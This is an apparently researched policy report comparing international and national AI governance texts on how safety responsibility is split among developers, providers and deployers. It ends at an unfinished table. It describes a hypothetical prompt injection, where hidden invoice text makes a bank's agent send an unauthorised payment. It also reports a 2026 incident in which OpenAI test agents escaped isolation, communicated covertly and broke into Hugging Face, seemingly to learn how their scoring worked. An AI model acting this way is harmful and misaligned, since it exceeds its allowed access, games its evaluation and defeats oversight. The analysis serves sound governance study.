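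IMDA recommends that people approve certain actions before an agent takes them, particularly those that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making a payment. Unlike UNESCO, it also advises on how to keep these approvals from becoming a formality, through short, clear approval requests, training in how agents typically fail, and regular audits of whether the approvals are effective. An audit might find, for example, that an employee approved 300 payments in an hour. IMDA does not suggest a limit, and it accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical.

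The framework relies mainly on contracts to assign responsibility to companies higher up the supply chain. A deployer should agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk, and it could deny the agent access to sensitive data or use a different product. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms with a local software firm, but it will have much less influence over a leading model developer that offers every customer the same contract.

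IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework in May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version distinguishes firms that provide a platform for building agents from those that provide a complete system. This matters because a platform provider may never learn what its customers' agents do. The new version also treats third-party agents as a risk factor. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* reports more than ten case studies of how organisations apply the framework. However, Rajah & Tann contributed to the update, and careless organisations are unlikely to volunteer as examples.

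### Japan's three roles

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business replaced three older sets of guidelines. According to the consultancy TIMEWELL, the communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) published the first version on 19 April 2024 and the current version, 1.2, on 31 March 2026. The ministries chose a non-binding text because laws take time to catch up with the technology and detailed obligations might hold back innovation.

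MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) divides businesses, including public bodies that use AI, into three roles. Two of these roles, "providers" and "business users", are deployers in the sense used here.

| Role | What the business does | Main safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and trains AI models and systems | Study possible harm in advance, build in safeguards, define the range of safe use, pass on known risks, keep records |
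| Provider | Builds AI into a product or service and supplies it | Stay within the developer's range of safe use, check how the customer's setting differs from what the developer expected, add safeguards, share information about incidents |
| Business user | Uses the product in its own business | Follow the provider's instructions, check that the system works as specified, enter accurate data, understand the risks before relying on the output |

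The provider's duty to compare settings fills a gap that the X-ray case exposed in the OECD Recommendation. Under the Japanese guidelines, the software firm should at least have found out that the hospital's old machine differed from the machines the developer had in mind.

Businesses in all three roles should make sure that people can control the AI where necessary, plan for emergencies and appoint someone responsible for accountability. They should also keep logs, partly so that investigators can find the cause of an accident and settle who must pay for the damage. Developers of the most advanced systems should also refer to the G7's Hiroshima code, and MIC and METI expect those that follow it to take part in the OECD's reporting.

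The three lists overlap on purpose, since the ministries want each business to read the others' duties as well as its own. But a business can have more than one role, and the guidelines do not settle which duties come first if two companies each think the other is the provider. They recommend that businesses clarify their shares of responsibility through contracts or voluntary commitments. Even a clear contract can divide responsibility badly, because the stronger party may use it to pass a risk to someone who can do nothing about it. The ministries provide an appendix on contracts to help with this. Mondaq's *Publication of the AI Guidelines for Business Version 1.1* describes it as covering the allocation of risk in complex supply chains.

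Much of the wording is soft. Many passages begin with "it is important that", and businesses should often act only to a "reasonable extent". The only consequence that MIC and METI mention for doing too little is that a company may lose business if society considers its efforts inadequate. That may worry a well-known bank, but probably not a small supplier the public has never heard of.

### The AI Promotion Act

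Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came into full effect that September. The business guidelines are more than a year older and do not depend on it. As the Act's name suggests, its main purpose is to encourage research on AI and its use, but three of its provisions give the government some basis for dealing with unsafe conduct:

- **Article 7** requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act.
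- **Article 13** instructs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. It adopted these in December 2025 to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved in AI.
- **Article 16** instructs the government to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights or interests. On the basis of its findings, it can give businesses guidance and advice and take other necessary measures.

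The duty to cooperate is law, so it is formally stronger than anything in the guidelines. However, the Act contains no fines or other penalties, which Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Updates AI Business Guidelines to v1.01* calls unusual. It also gives officials no power to search a company's offices or order it to withdraw a product. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Act imposes a binding obligation to cooperate but has little precision, and it delegates to the government the power to investigate but not to punish.

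This still improves on a purely voluntary text in one respect. A company that refuses to explain an incident to the government can no longer claim that nobody had a right to ask. Officials could also publicize the refusal, which would make the guidelines' vague commercial threat more specific. Whether a company gives in would depend on how much it needs the goodwill of Japanese customers and ministries, and a foreign model developer may need it less than a Japanese bank does.

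### A bank's agent makes an unauthorised payment

Suppose a bank has an agent that answers customers' questions and moves money between their own accounts. A local software firm supplied the agent and built it on a foreign company's model. The bank's policy requires an employee to approve any payment to someone else. A customer uploads an invoice and asks what one of the charges means. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, and the agent sends 5,000 dollars from the customer's account without asking anyone.

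Three things went wrong. The model obeyed instructions in a document that it should only have read. The software firm's payment tool did not check for an employee's approval. The bank gave the agent access to outside payments although it only needed to move money between a customer's own accounts. The two texts assign these failures differently:

| Failure | Singapore's framework for agents | Japan's guidelines |
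|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed hidden text | The bank should have tested the agent against such attacks and covered security in its contracts | The developer should have built in safeguards and warned the software firm of the risk |
| The payment tool did not check for approval | The bank should have tested whether the agent asks for approval when it has to | The software firm, as provider, should have added safeguards |
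| The agent had more access than it needed | The bank should have given it only the minimum | The bank should have kept the agent under control and within its intended use |

In Singapore, the customer can approach the bank, which deployed the agent and remains accountable for what it did, even though the model and the payment tool came from others. The bank should have given the customer a human contact for such problems, and its logs should show how the payment happened. The bank can then turn to the software firm under their contract, and the software firm can turn to the developer under theirs. IMDA also suggests telling users about their own responsibilities, such as double-checking what an agent tells them. That would not have helped here, because the customer never saw the payment before it left the account.

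This arrangement is weak because the bank must answer for a flaw it cannot repair. It can limit the damage by removing the agent's access to payments, but many other banks may be running the same model. If the foreign developer's standard contract excludes responsibility for such attacks, the bank or the software firm bears the loss, and the developer has less reason to fix the model.

Japan's guidelines give the developer its own duty, which is the better starting point for preventing another incident. But the division is less convenient for the customer, because each company can blame another. The bank's role is also uncertain. It is a business user if it only runs the software firm's service. If it connected the agent to its payment system and offered it to customers as its own service, it may also be a provider, in which case it should have added safeguards itself. A bank that was only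 a business user could argue that it had followed the supplier's instructions, which did not mention hidden text. This defence would not fully excuse the bank, because all businesses should keep AI under human control where the risk calls for it.

The Japanese government could study the incident under Article 16 and advise all three companies, and the Act would require them to cooperate. The government would probably wait for more than one faulty payment before doing so. Officials could most easily get answers from the bank and the software firm, which are in Japan, but only the developer could correct the model for everyone.

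Neither text determines who bears the loss of 5,000 dollars. That depends on the customer's agreement with the bank, the contracts between the three companies, and banking and consumer law. Both texts could still affect the outcome. If the bank's lawyers argued that nobody could have foreseen the payment, the customer could reply that months earlier a government agency had publicly recommended human approval before payments. The financial supervisor could make the same point, and unlike IMDA or the two Japanese ministries, it has direct authority over the bank.

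## The United Kingdom and Australia: principles first, legislation postponed

The United Kingdom built its AI policy on the powers regulators already had. A financial supervisor, for example, can question a bank about its AI agent even if the country has no AI law. In March 2023 the government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. Australia had published principles for companies in 2019. Both governments later proposed legal duties but then postponed them.

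### Five principles for existing regulators

The British principles resemble the OECD's:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work safely throughout their life cycle, with continual attention to their risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
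- **Accountability and governance:** there should be effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of accountability.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to contest harmful decisions, though the government created no new rights for this purpose.

The UK government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It said, for example, that a chatbot answering questions for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. A health regulator already knows how diagnosis goes wrong, whereas a new AI agency would have to learn. But regulators may interpret the same principle differently. A bank that uses AI to score loan applications answers to both the financial regulator and the data protection regulator, which may disagree about what is fair.

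The white paper did not set out how developers, deployers and others in the supply chain should share responsibility for following the principles, because the government considered it too early to decide. Each regulator could work this out for the companies it supervised, but not for a developer outside its remit.

### Two legal duties that never arrived

The UK government expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, when Parliament had time. Regulators would have had to take the principles into account but could have departed from them for good reason. The duty would have affected companies only indirectly, but someone could have gone to court to challenge a regulator that ignored the principles altogether.

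The government reserved the right to drop the duty if regulators managed without it. In February 2024 it decided to keep the voluntary approach for now, and asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

The Labour Party proposed to regulate developers directly. Its 2024 manifesto, which oliritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election that July, but its first legislative programme mentioned the aim without listing a bill. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then promised legislation for 2025. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying it to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright. At the start of December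 2026 the government still had no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### A model that no regulator covers

Suppose a developer supplies the same general-purpose model to a bank, a clinic and the public, and the model is also good at breaking into computer networks. The financial regulator can question the bank. The medicines regulator can act if the clinic's product counts as a medical device, and the data protection regulator can act if someone misuses personal data. None of them is clearly responsible for making the developer test the model's hacking ability before release.

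The government acknowledged this gap in February 2024, accepting that highly capable general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit and that this could leave some risks without effective safeguards. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described the policy in the Commons as "robust regulation at the point of use". This approach places most of the legal pressure on deployers rather than developers.

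The AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in November 2023, fills part of the gap by testing models. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan reported that the institute had tested more than 30 models, before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, who can therefore decline. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld what was then its latest model from the institute.

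Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* explains that the institute also can't order a developer to change anything, because its guidance is non-binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models for testing but object that British and American government testers use different methods. Their objection is reasonable, because two sets of tests cost more and can give conflicting results. But a common method would not help if a developer refused to take part.

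Pressure for a law has grown as models have become more dangerous. The blogger oliritchie concedes that the case for regulating models relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities in 2024, but argues that Anthropic's Mythos has made it concrete by uncovering thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published by UK Parliament. The main practical objection to a law is that most leading developers are foreign. Britain could set conditions for offering a model to British customers, but a developer might then release it there later or not at all.

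### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and he proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes members will agree to the Compact at the summit that November.

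There is no draft text yet. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four elements, which the government calls guardrails:

| Element | Who would have to act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Nobody named | Who steps in, and at what point |
| Governments and the public learn about the risks | Developers, who should share what they know and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and how quickly is quick enough |
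| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Developers and independent evaluators | Who chooses the evaluators, and what access they get |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Nobody named | Which uses and users to exclude |

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and these could fill some of the gaps. For now, Burnham has asked states to agree on the four elements and offered them the institute's expertise. He has asked companies to be transparent and responsible and to work with the institute on standards, but they can still decline the offer of independent evaluation.

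The wording on incidents is vaguer than that of a bill the same government is already taking through Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and energy suppliers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for companies that neglect security. If a hospital were attacked with the help of an AI model, it would have a legal deadline for reporting the attack, but the model's developer would only be asked to act quickly. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

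The institute's own warning makes the first element look particularly difficult. Its directors briefed Burnham the day before he spoke, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. To show how far AI research already depends on AI, they noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

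If they are right, no developer can honestly guarantee that its AI will do "what we want", and a G20 promise would not change that. A developer can still promise to watch for failures, give independent evaluators access and stop if the results are bad. The Compact covers the first two, as well as stepping in when a system goes wrong. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not yet have a rule for when a company should not build or release a model at all.

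### Why Britain wants international principles first

Asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. This order has some advantages. Developers would prefer one set of rules to twenty, and Britain might have to rewrite a law passed in 2027 if the G20 later agreed on something else. An agreement that included the United States and China would also cover most of the leading developers.

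However, a national law does not have to wait for an international one. Britain could pass a basic duty to report incidents now and adjust the details later, and it could more easily persuade other governments to accept a duty it had already imposed at home. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to risk. In its reply of 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators, as it had in 2023. Ten days later, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the 2027 summit.

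Companies promised in the Paris Declaration to follow standards for general-purpose models, but the delay also leaves it unclear which British authority would set those standards.

### The G20 statement of September 2026

Burnham needs the agreement of governments that endorsed a very different text three months earlier. Ministers of the G20 (2026) met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued their *Innovation Ministerial Statement* on 2 September. They called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" when governing new technologies, while allowing for international discussions. The United States hosted the meeting, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents the result as a way to give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest.

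The ministers acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019 but gave developers no safety duties of their own. In a set of "Carolina Principles", they supported real-world testing as a way to bring products to market faster, but did not require products to pass a test before release. They also affirmed that consumers would decide through competition which AI models best meet their needs. Competition may work for a chatbot that gives poor answers, because its users can switch to another, but it gives little protection to a company when someone attacks its network with a model the company never bought.

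The ministers preferred to apply existing rules for each sector and to limit new ones to "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". The preference for existing rules is close to British policy since 2023. A powerful model that falls under no regulator is a good example of a gap in existing frameworks, so Burnham could present the Compact as consistent with the statement, as long as each country implemented it through its own law.

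An international inspectorate would be much harder to agree on. Before the Chapel Hill meeting, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The Compact's independent checks might therefore have to come from existing organisations, such as national AI institutes and private evaluators.

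*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), an article for the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. Either country could block the Compact, because the G20 works by consensus. Burnham believes Britain can act as an "honest broker" because of its relations with both countries and with the EU, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China have agreed on AI before, when both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, though it committed them to very little.

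*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, an earlier Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), was more pessimistic. It suggested that rapid progress on global AI governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis, once the consequences of doing nothing were too serious. The incidents of 2026 have led more leaders to take up the subject, but the G20 ministers adopted their statement after the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident was evidently not enough to change their position.

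### The Dumfries House Principles

Four days after Burnham's announcement, the Ditchley Foundation, a British organiser of discussions on international affairs, published ten principles that ask less of governments and companies. It developed them in confidential talks with participants in King Charles's September meeting with AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The principles include statements that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that caution at the frontier is common sense, and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). As with UNESCO's rule, it is not clear which humans would be accountable.

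It is also uncertain how far the companies have committed themselves. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories but finds it unclear whether the principles bind them. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies only as participants who contributed to the text, which would mean the companies have promised nothing. It also denies any aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

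The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praising the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about values. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to be clear about who is accountable at each stage, from design to decommissioning.

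### Australia's eight principles and their first trial

Australia published its eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles in November 2019. They cover human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. The accountability principle is the most useful for assigning responsibility, because it states that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life cycle should be identifiable and accountable for the outcomes. Each organisation still decides who these people are.

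The Australian government tested the principles with a few companies, including National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and the small firm Flamingo AI. It concluded that the principles were relevant to organisations of every size. It also found that the ethical issues could be complex, and that businesses needed training, case studies and methods to deal with them. Participants expected the government to follow the principles too.

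These findings came from volunteers, most of them large companies with specialist staff. If a major bank needed worked examples to apply a principle such as "reliability and safety", a small business would probably find the principle alone even less useful. The pilot also could not show whether the principles prevented any harm, because it included no comparison with similar projects that did not use them.

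### Ten guardrails and a law that did not follow

In September 2024 the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which turned the broad principles into ten "guardrails". An organisation should:

1. set up an accountability process
2. manage risks
3. protect its systems and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test systems and monitor them in use
5. make human control possible
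6. tell people when they are dealing with AI
7. let those affected challenge the outcome
8. share information along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. consult the people its systems affect

The first version of the standard was mainly for deployers, which are far more numerous in Australia than developers of large models. Under it, the hospital should test its X-ray program in its own setting and ask the software firm about the model and its data. But the hospital can only pass on what its suppliers are willing to disclose, and the standard could not compel a foreign developer to answer.

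On the same day, the government proposed a mandatory version that would have addressed this problem. It would have covered both developers and deployers, and applied to high-risk uses and to general-purpose models whose uses nobody can fully foresee. The first nine guardrails were nearly the same as in the voluntary standard, but the tenth would have required companies to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that they comply with the other nine, and certify the result. Somebody would therefore have had to examine the records that companies keep under the guardrails, which the voluntary standard does not require.

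The government proposed three ways to write the guardrails into law. It could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy. The choice mattered most for general-purpose models, because amending laws for medicine, finance and other sectors might have left the same gap as in Britain.

The Australian government chose none of the three options. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing law had found where the gaps were. Reviewing the law first is sensible if the reviews are quick, since a new rule may only repeat what consumer or privacy law already requires. But it also puts the burden of proof on those who want a rule, and a new kind of model may cause harm before the reviews are finished.

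Later texts moved further from legislation:

| Text | Main content | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for AI Adoption (October 2025) | Replaces the ten voluntary guardrails with six practices, for both developers and deployers | Begins with deciding who is accountable, but leaves the decision to each organisation |
| National AI Plan (December 2025) | Relies on existing laws and regulators, and supports investment and skills | Gives developers no new legal duty to test models |

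The other five practices in the guidance are to understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor systems, and maintain human control. It has a short version for organisations new to AI and a longer one for specialists, in response to the need for practical help identified in the pilot years earlier. The guidance is probably easier to use than the 2024 standard, but a company that ignores it faces no more consequences than before.

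The Australian government also created an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with it in May 2026. Australia now has much the same arrangement as Britain, with existing regulators responsible for how companies use AI and a government institute studying the most capable models.

In September 2026 Australia's leader joined the Call for Control, which asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. Two years earlier, his government had proposed requiring developers of high-risk systems to test them, and it could return to that proposal without waiting for other countries.

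## Who bears the safety duty: where the texts agree and differ

Britain and Australia put most of the pressure on the organisations that use AI, while the summit texts and the White House pledges put it on the companies that build the strongest models. The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Who has to act | Main safety duty | Stage | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | All AI actors, by role | Manage risks and keep records | Whole life cycle | "Should" |
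| OECD due diligence guidance (2026) | Multinational companies that supply, build or use AI | Prevent and remedy harm they are involved in | Whole life cycle | "Should" |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | States first, then AI actors | Ensure that a person or organisation is responsible | Whole life cycle | "Should" |
| UN resolution 78/265 (2024) | States and companies | Promote testing, respect human rights | Before deployment and in use | Mostly "encourages" |
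| Global Digital Compact (2024) | States, which also call on companies | Provide safeguards, oversight and remedies | Mostly unspecified | States "commit" |
| G7 Hiroshima Code (2023) | Developers of the most advanced systems | Test, secure and report on models | Before and after release | Mostly "should" |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Developers of frontier models | Make models safe, for example through testing | Whole life cycle | "Particularly strong responsibility" |
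| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | States, working with companies | Find shared risk thresholds | Unspecified | An "ambition" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | Set thresholds, and stop if a model can't stay below them | Development and deployment | "Commit" |
| Call for Control (2026) | Companies, governments and UN members | Test models with independent evaluators | Before deployment | A request |
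| Paris Declaration (2026) | Developers and governments that signed | Follow recognised standards, be able to shut models down | Training, internal use and release | "Commit", with qualifications |
| White House pledges (2023) | Companies that signed | Test models and report on them | Mostly before release | "Commit" |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies | Run internal controls and have them audited | Training and use | A "morally binding" promise |
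| China's Ethical Norms (2021) | Managers, researchers, suppliers and users | Monitor systems and keep humans able to stop them | Whole life cycle | Guidance with some prohibitions |
| China's Safety Framework (2024–2026) | Developers, providers and users | Assess risks and prepare emergency controls | Whole life cycle | Technical advice |
| China's AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 17 companies | Set up safety teams and red-team models | Mostly unspecified | A pledge |
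| Singapore's frameworks (2024, 2026) | Model developers and deployers; for agents, mainly deployers | Divide duties by control, approve risky actions | Development and use | Recommendations |
| Japan's business guidelines (2026) | Developers, providers and business users | Build in safeguards and pass on warnings | Whole life cycle | Often "it is important that" |
| UK principles (2023) | Existing regulators | Apply five principles to uses of AI | Mostly in use | A request to regulators |
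| Australia's guidance (2025) | Organisations that develop or use AI | Decide who is accountable, test and monitor | Whole life cycle | Advice |

The G20 ministers' statement and the Dumfries House Principles are missing because they do not assign a safety duty to any particular group. The Manchester Compact has no draft text yet.

Texts with stronger wording tend to apply to fewer organisations. "Commit" appears mostly in texts where companies or governments made the promise themselves, while texts addressed to everyone use "should" or something weaker. A developer that has signed nothing is therefore covered only by the more weakly worded texts.

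### What the early document counts found

Early researchers mostly counted how many AI ethics documents mentioned each principle. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents and found five principles in more than half of them: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted the content of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. All 36 covered fairness, 97 percent covered accountability and 81 percent covered safety and security.

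The largest of the three counts, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), was written for CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee on AI. It reviewed 116 documents from before the end of February 2020 and found growing agreement on the same five principles as in 2019, although no principle appeared in every document. It also found that the documents "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice".

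These studies support each other less than they seem to. Ienca and Vayena, who had co-written the 2019 study, reused its categories and drew on the document lists of both earlier studies. They also excluded texts from intergovernmental organisations and read documents in only seven European languages, so their sample left out the OECD Recommendation and any document available only in Chinese or Japanese.

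The counts also can't show who is responsible. For part of the CAHAI review, software marked a principle as present if a document contained at least one match for a set of search terms. A company statement that supports "responsible AI" and a ministry document that holds hospitals responsible for faulty programs could therefore each add one to the same total. The 2019 study's responsibility category also included accountability, liability and acting with integrity, which can fall on different parties.

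Jobin and her colleagues noted that the AI ethics documents they reviewed rarely defined responsibility. The documents named various parties as responsible, including developers, designers and whole industries, and some disagreed on whether an AI system could be accountable for its own actions.

Ienca and Vayena concluded that policymakers should clear up such ambiguities. They also warned that companies might promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules. Critics of the White House accord raised the same objection six years later.

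More recent work, such as the 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues, counts provisions instead of principles. Counting provisions is more useful for identifying who is responsible, because a provision usually describes an action and often names who should take it.

### Where the texts agree

The texts agree most clearly that people or organisations, not machines, are responsible for what AI does. UNESCO and the Chinese norms state this outright, and Singapore applies it to agents. The Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, affirms "responsibility and accountability for all actors in the AI ecosystem", based on their role. Under these texts, a company can't excuse itself by saying that its agent acted alone. This agreement was easy to reach, though, because it leaves open which person or organisation is responsible.

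Most of the texts also cover the whole life cycle, or at least more than the release. The main exceptions, the 2023 White House pledges and the Call for Control, concentrate on testing before a model reaches customers. Covering the whole life cycle closes some gaps, but it doesn't settle who should act first when several organisations are involved at the same stage.

The texts also broadly support giving developers of the strongest models additional duties. China and the United States both accepted this at Bletchley, and Japan refers such developers to the Hiroshima Code. The OECD Recommendation has no separate rule for them, but their greater ability to act should still add to their duties. British policy comes closest to an exception because British regulators deal mainly with uses of AI, but Britain has signed several texts that place responsibility first on developers.

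The Paris Declaration also refers to a "common responsibility" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true, but a developer could cite this passage to share the blame for an accident that it could have prevented by itself.

### Where they differ

UNESCO mostly asks states to regulate companies, while the Seoul commitments and the White House accord rely on companies to regulate themselves. If a developer skips its safety tests, the failure would seem to be the government's under the first approach and the company's under the second. Each approach works badly when the responsible party is unwilling to act, as when a government declines to regulate or a company finds its promise too expensive to keep.

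The texts also differ in how much they assign responsibility by a party's role and how much by its ability to act. Japan starts from roles, Singapore's 2024 framework starts from the control each party has, and the OECD uses both. Several recent texts put more weight on roles, including the Paris Declaration and the OECD's second questionnaire for developers. Assigning responsibility by role, however, gives little guidance on how to divide the work inside a company that builds, tests and uses the same model.

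The most important difference is probably who decides how much risk is acceptable, because that determines what the other duties mean in practice. The OECD rules out "unreasonable" risk without defining it. Each company sets its own limit under the Seoul commitments, whereas the Paris signatories promised to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise. China's regulator can decide in practice whether a public chatbot is acceptable. If two developers found the same dangerous ability in their models, only one might therefore have to act.

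Users have duties in some texts and almost none in others. UNESCO counts them among the AI actors, and under the Chinese norms they should avoid misuse and report flaws. Singapore mostly treats them as people to protect. The White House accord does not mention duties for users, and Trump has treated misuse as a matter for law enforcement. Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

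Responsibility is also unclear for open-weight models. Someone who removes a downloaded model's safeguards has arguably taken on the role of developer, and with it a developer's responsibility. The platform that hosts the altered model might also bear some responsibility, because it is able to take the model down. The Paris Declaration acknowledges the danger but gives hosting platforms no specific duty. Hugging Face, the largest such platform, signed the declaration, but the main company promises in it are for "developers of frontier models", so it is unclear how many of them apply to Hugging Face.

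Finally, the texts differ on models that a company uses only internally. A duty to test a product before its release may never apply to a research model that the company does not plan to release. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, listed the 2023 testing pledge under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public". The Seoul commitments, the accord and the Paris Declaration apply earlier, during development or training. An accident in July 2026 showed why this difference matters.

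### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had fewer safeguards than its public products because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. Agents running on these models got around the controls that should have isolated them. They communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Much of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

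OpenAI let two employees of the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many had been working on tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, and some joined after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

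The order of events shows who could have acted, and when:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the unauthorised communication channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI's security team responds and makes repairs, and the tests later resume |
| 8 July | Agents get around the repairs and communicate again |
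| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, begin stopping the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The late-May warning did not have the effect it should have. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents had been communicating, or how significant this was. Hugging Face then went public before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

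Several parties contributed to the accident. OpenAI built the model and ran the tests, but the agents also exploited flaws in other companies' software and in Hugging Face's systems, and the test's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks. Even so, responsibility is easier to assign here than in the hospital case, because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer and could have stopped the tests at any time.

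The outside investigation is better evidence about the agents than about the people in charge of them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing another incident, the earlier events in training or the attack on its own network. The fullest public account of how staff missed the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text, though the investigators state that, apart from the removals they disclose, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

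METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The three researchers also admit that they chose some of their wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. These disclosures make their findings more credible, but they also show how much an outside investigation depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

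### What the texts in force required of OpenAI

OpenAI ran these tests partly to decide which safeguards its models needed before deployment. This kind of testing is part of the Seoul commitments and the 2023 pledges, so the company was carrying out one safety duty when the harm occurred. Most texts treat testing as a way to discover danger and contain much less about the danger that testing can create.

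The international and American texts in force at the time would have applied roughly as follows:

| Text | Who had to act | What it required here | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
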